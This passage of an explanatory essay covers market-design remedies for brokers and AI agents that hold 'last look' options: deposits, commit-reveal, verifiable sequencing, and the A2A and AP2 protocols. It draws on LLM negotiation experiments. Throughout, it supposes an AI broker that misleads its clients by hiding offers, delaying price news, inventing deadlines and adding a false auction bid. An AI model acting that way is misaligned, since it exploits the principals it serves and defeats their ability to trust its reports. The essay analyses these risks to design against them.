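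If the quote is half a second old and volatility is at its usual level, the broker would refuse about three requests in 100,000. At the volatility that Stevenson measured just before real requests, it would refuse 44%. The drawback of the band is that the importer goes without a trade when the market is busiest. A band that widens with volatility would reduce those refusals. The importer should know the formula in advance, though, and the market price should come from a source the broker doesn't control.

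The exporter gains nothing from this rule. The broker can still hold its offer back or delay news of a price cut.

### A deposit that the broker loses if it refuses

The broker could keep its right to refuse but put down a deposit, which it loses each time it uses that right. It will then refuse only if completing the trade would cost it more than the deposit. Let k be the deposit, d the half-spread and v the typical price move during the delay, all in basis points. The chance of refusal is

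Φ(−(d + k)/v)

To keep refusals to 1% of requests, d + k has to be about 2.33 times v, so

k = 2.33v − d

The table uses the same volatility and half-spread as before, for a $1 million trade.

| Time to decide | Value of the right to refuse | Deposit that keeps refusals to 1% | Average cost to an honest broker that fails once in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | $0.78 | $21 | $0.21 |
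| 10 seconds | $28 | $215 | $2.15 |
| 1 minute | $89 | $578 | $5.78 |
| 1 hour | $797 | $4,714 | $47 |

A deposit equal to the value of the right to refuse is much too small to prevent refusals. A broker that has an hour to decide and would forfeit a $797 deposit by refusing still refuses 34% of requests, because completing those trades would cost it more than the deposit.

As the last column shows, a large deposit can be costly for an honest broker, which sometimes fails to complete a trade because its software crashes or a supplier lets it down. If one request in 100 fails this way and the deposit is set for a one-hour wait, the broker loses an average of $47 per request, which is more than its fee. Deposits therefore suit short waits. They also have to rise with volatility. At Stevenson's volatility figure, the ten-second deposit would be about $1,300.

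If the importer receives the deposits that the broker forfeits by refusing trades, it still won't recover its whole loss, because the broker refuses only when the price has moved by more than the deposit plus the half-spread. The importer might also be tempted to request trades that it knows the broker can't complete. If a marketplace keeps the deposits, it profits from refusals.

The exporter could also ask for a deposit, which the broker would lose if it held the euros for an hour and then didn't buy them. The exporter would in effect be charging the broker for its option.

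### Sealed limits, and the party who never opens

A broker that knows one side's limit can exploit it before the other side commits. Commit-reveal prevents this by making both companies fix their numbers first:

1. Each company chooses its limit, adds a long random string and computes a hash, a short code that anyone can check later but nobody can work backwards from. Without the random string, the broker could hash every plausible price and look for a match.
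2. Each company sends its hash to the other by 8:05.
3. When both hashes have arrived, each company reveals its limit and its random string.
4. Each recomputes the other's hash to make sure the limit hasn't changed. If the importer's limit is at least as high as the exporter's, they trade halfway between the two.

If the buying company's limit is $1,000,100 and the selling company's is $1,000,000, they trade at the midpoint, $1,000,050. The broker can't see either limit while the other can still change. As in a batch auction, either company can still misstate its limit.

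The difficulty is in the third step, where whoever reveals second has a last look. If the exporter reveals first, the importer learns that the exporter would accept $1,000,000. The importer can then refuse to reveal its own limit and offer $1,000,001, saving $49. It can also wait to see whether the euro falls.

A deposit can discourage this if it is large enough for the time allowed. Another solution is to let a third party open the sealed limit. *MEV Makes Everyone Happy under Greedy Sequencing Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes blockchain designs in which a committee fixes the order of transactions before it can read them, for example by sharing a decryption key among its members. In the importer's deal, any three of five independent keyholders might be able to open a sealed limit. The importer could no longer keep its limit sealed by walking away, but both companies would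 have to trust that no three keyholders would open it early.

### Committing at the same instant, or in random order

The two companies could also agree that neither has committed until a neutral record holds both signatures. The euros and the dollars then change hands together or not at all, so the broker can't buy from the exporter and then decide whether to sell to the importer, and neither company can pay without being paid.

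This works only if either company can withdraw until the second signature arrives. Otherwise, an exporter that signs at 8:00 gives the importer a free option until the importer signs at 8:55. The drawback is that the deal may fall through at any moment before the second signature. Both companies also need to send their signatures straight to the record, because a broker that delivers them can choose when the deal happens.

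Random order is a weaker remedy. If a coin toss determines which company commits first, each holds the option half the time. That is fair over hundreds of deals, but a company that trades only once may lose the toss. Random order helps more when a broker collects offers from several sellers, because the broker can't choose to show the importer's agent the offer with the highest commission first. An agent that always takes the first offer will still overpay, but it will no longer favour the same seller every time.

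The broker shouldn't run the draw, because it could keep drawing until it liked the result. The two companies could each seal a number and decide the draw by whether the sum is odd or even. But whoever opens second will know the result first, and may refuse to open theirs.

### Letting the principals see the offers

If the exporter's agent posts its signed offers where the importer's agent can read them, the importer sees the price cut at 8:10. The broker then can't hide an offer, delay the news or invent a deadline, and none of the other terms prevents all three.

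Two companies that can see each other's offers may deal without the broker, which could then lose its fee. The broker would therefore want its fee in advance, or a contract entitling it to a fee if the companies it introduced trade within, say, six months. The agents should share only offers and keep limits and deadlines private.

A direct channel doesn't remove the option in an open offer, which passes from the broker to the importer's agent.

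### An order of trades that anyone can check

A broker with many clients also decides whose trade goes first. The block builders described earlier have the same power on a blockchain. In *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, Ferreira and Parkes (2022) look for ordering rules that anyone can check from the public record.

Nobody can verify that the obvious first-come, first-served rule was followed, because messages take time to travel and honest observers in different places may receive them in different orders. A builder can claim that an order arrived late or never arrived. A broker could likewise claim that a price cut the exporter sent at 8:10 arrived at 8:21.

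Ferreira and Parkes propose a greedy sequencing rule that ignores arrival times. If the current price is above the price at the start of the block, the next trade must be a sale. Otherwise, it must be a purchase. Once only sales or only purchases remain, the builder may put them in any order.

In the earlier example, a builder made $299 in a pool of 1,000 ether and $3 million by buying ahead of a customer and selling afterwards. The builder's purchase raises the price, so the greedy rule requires a sale next, and the builder's own sale is the only one available. The builder gets back the $15,000 it spent, and the customer then receives the full 9.90 ether.

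The rule guarantees that each customer whose order goes into the block either gets a price at least as good as if theirs were the only order in it, or gets a worse price that gains the builder nothing. A customer may still pay more because another customer bought first.

No ordering rule can eliminate the builder's risk-free profit in every case. Ferreira and Parkes prove this with three identical orders that each buy two tokens and three that each sell one. However a rule arranges them, two of the sales together bring in more than one of the purchases costs. The rule can't depend on who owns each order, so the builder may own those three.

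That profit does not have to hurt customers. Suppose two customers each spend $30,000 on ether. After the first purchase, the builder sells the pool 9.90 ether for $30,000, which returns the price to where it started. The ether is worth $29,703 elsewhere, so the builder makes $297. The second customer then gets 9.90 ether instead of 9.71. Li and colleagues show that when the pool charges no trading fee, a builder that follows their profit-maximising strategy always leaves every customer at least as well off as if that customer had traded alone. With a fee, they prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can find it quickly in every case, but a builder can still make money without it.

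An AI broker would escape many of these constraints. The greedy rule restricts the order of trades, but the builder can still leave orders out and add its own. Ferreira and Parkes also assume that a different builder handles each block. A broker that handles every order all day could push the price up in one round and profit from the increase in the next. Li and colleagues hold outside prices fixed for about 12 seconds while the builder assembles a block, so their result doesn't cover profits from waiting.

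### What current agent protocols provide

Agent2Agent (A2A) is Google's standard for messages between agents, and more than 150 organisations had adopted it by 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), version 1.0 is the first stable release and adds signed "agent cards", the profiles in which agents describe themselves. A signed card helps prove who an agent is, but doesn't show what it has offered.

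A2A treats each job as a task with a status, such as working, completed or rejected. A broker could accurately report "working" for an hour while it watched the price. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes a request to cancel a task, but the request takes effect only if the other agent supports cancellation. Timestamps are now precise to the millisecond, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. This helps a client measure delays if it trusts the clock that sets the timestamps.

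Payment protocols come closer to a binding offer. Under AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, the seller signs the list of goods and the price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says this signals that the seller will fulfil the order. The buyer, or an agent with the buyer's authority, then signs a "mandate" for that exact purchase. The seller checks the mandate and sends a signed receipt that records the time, whether the purchase succeeded, and an error code if it didn't. These records would help an auditor look for late refusals.

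But the seller still answers last. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a receipt whether the seller accepts or refuses, but sets no deadline for sending it. An open mandate is the buyer's advance permission to shop within limits. After presenting one, an agent shopping on its own may not present another until it receives a refusal. This rule sensibly stops the agent from buying twice, but it also keeps the buyer waiting if the seller doesn't respond.

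An expiry time limits that wait. AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than the task needs. The example in its documentation, for a pair of trainers, lasts an hour. An expiry time is optional for the final mandate that the seller checks.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handles the shopping before an AP2 payment. In the August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, a checkout expires after six hours unless the seller chooses another time. Holding a firm price that long is harmless for most goods, but the exporter selling its euros this way would give the buyer an option worth about $2,000.

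However, it isn't clear that the price would be firm. Before completing a sale, the seller compares the signed terms with its current record of the checkout. If the total has changed, the terms no longer match, and the buyer may be left with proof of the old price but no deal. The extension lists seven error codes for problems such as a missing signature or an expired mandate, but none for a changed price.

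Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a rival standard from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, in which an agent creates, updates and completes a checkout. The checkout can also end as cancelled. The Machine Payments Protocol can instead make each commitment small. Mao and colleagues describe how a buyer can put money in escrow and sign vouchers as it uses a service, so either side can stop with little at stake. This suits a service used bit by bit, such as a data feed, much better than a single item, such as a gearbox.

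These protocols all deal mainly with messages and payments. AP2's current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, which an AI broker might well need to do. Aldridge notes that agents have standards for using tools, paying and identifying themselves, but none for deciding which agent gets something that several of them want.

### Making language models follow the rules

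Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tried adding negotiation rules to A2A. They wrote the rules as message formats, and a program between the agents returned any message that broke a rule. They used two Llama models that were far behind the best available.

In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. The best division was worth 400 to the two agents combined, and an even split of both goods was worth 300. The test included 30 negotiations for each model under each set of rules.

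| Model and rules | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average value of deals, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed formats | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed formats and checker | 100% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed formats | 100% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed formats and checker | 100% | 83% |

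The rise to 100% overstates the improvement. The researchers read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed. The model's true rate was therefore about 97%, and a difference of one or two deals in 30 could be chance. The formats did help the larger model find better deals. The checker's clearest effect was to make results more consistent, mainly for the smaller model.

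A separate test used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid one's true value, because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so once, and winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

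The right bidder won every time with both models, so the outcomes alone didn't show the difference. It would have mattered against a closer rival. A bidder that offers 75 for something worth 90 loses to a rival that offers 80, and one that offers 100 may have to pay 95. Rules that make honest bidding the best strategy don't guarantee that an agent will bid honestly, and changing an agent's model may change how it bids without any visible sign.

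In another test, three agents tried to divide up a set of tasks. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded, perhaps because of faults in the test.

None of this work tested timing. In the bargaining format, the deadline is a number of turns that nobody can change once the negotiation starts, so an agent could spend an hour on a single turn without missing the deadline. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't measure how much delay the checker adds, and they acknowledge that it can't detect manipulation in a message that follows the format.

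Their auction format also has a weakness if a broker runs it. Each bidder sends a hash so that it can't change its bid later, but it sends the bid itself at the same time, so the auctioneer can read the bid. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a dishonest auctioneer that saw bids of 90 and 65 could add a false bid of 89 and make the winner pay 89 instead of 65. Ferreira and Parkes mention this as a known problem with second-price auctions. Bidders could prevent it by sending only the hash until bidding closes.

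### What a binding offer costs

Whoever makes a firm offer will try to recover the cost of the option it gives away. Suppose half of the people who receive an offer accept at once. The other half wait until the last moment and accept only if the price has moved enough to make it worthwhile. To break even, the offerer needs a margin d that satisfies

d = v·φ(d/v) − d·Φ(−d/v)

The left side is what it earns from someone who accepts at once, and the right side is what it loses to someone who waits. The solution is d ≈ 0.276v.

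| How long the offer stays open | Margin needed per $1 million |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $9 |
| 10 seconds | $30 |
| 30 seconds | $51 |
| 1 minute | $73 |
| 1 hour | $563 |

People who accept an offer at once pay a wider margin to cover the offerer's losses to those who wait, much as slow currency traders pay for dealers' losses to snipers. AI agents may make this worse, because they can watch a price for an hour with very little effort. If three quarters of recipients waited, the margins would roughly double. An offerer can charge more or keep its offers open for less time, and dealers in fast markets will probably do both.

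Slow agents lose the most from either change. An importer's agent that needs thirty seconds to decide can't use a ten-second offer, so it has to find one that lasts at least thirty seconds. By these figures it pays $51, compared with $9 for an agent that answers within a second. It can avoid most of that cost the same way it does when making offers itself, by setting its limit beforehand and leaving the rest to ordinary software.

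A firm offer costs a supplier very little where margins are wide, as in machine parts. The main risk is running out of stock, which the supplier can manage by promising each gearbox to only one buyer at a time.
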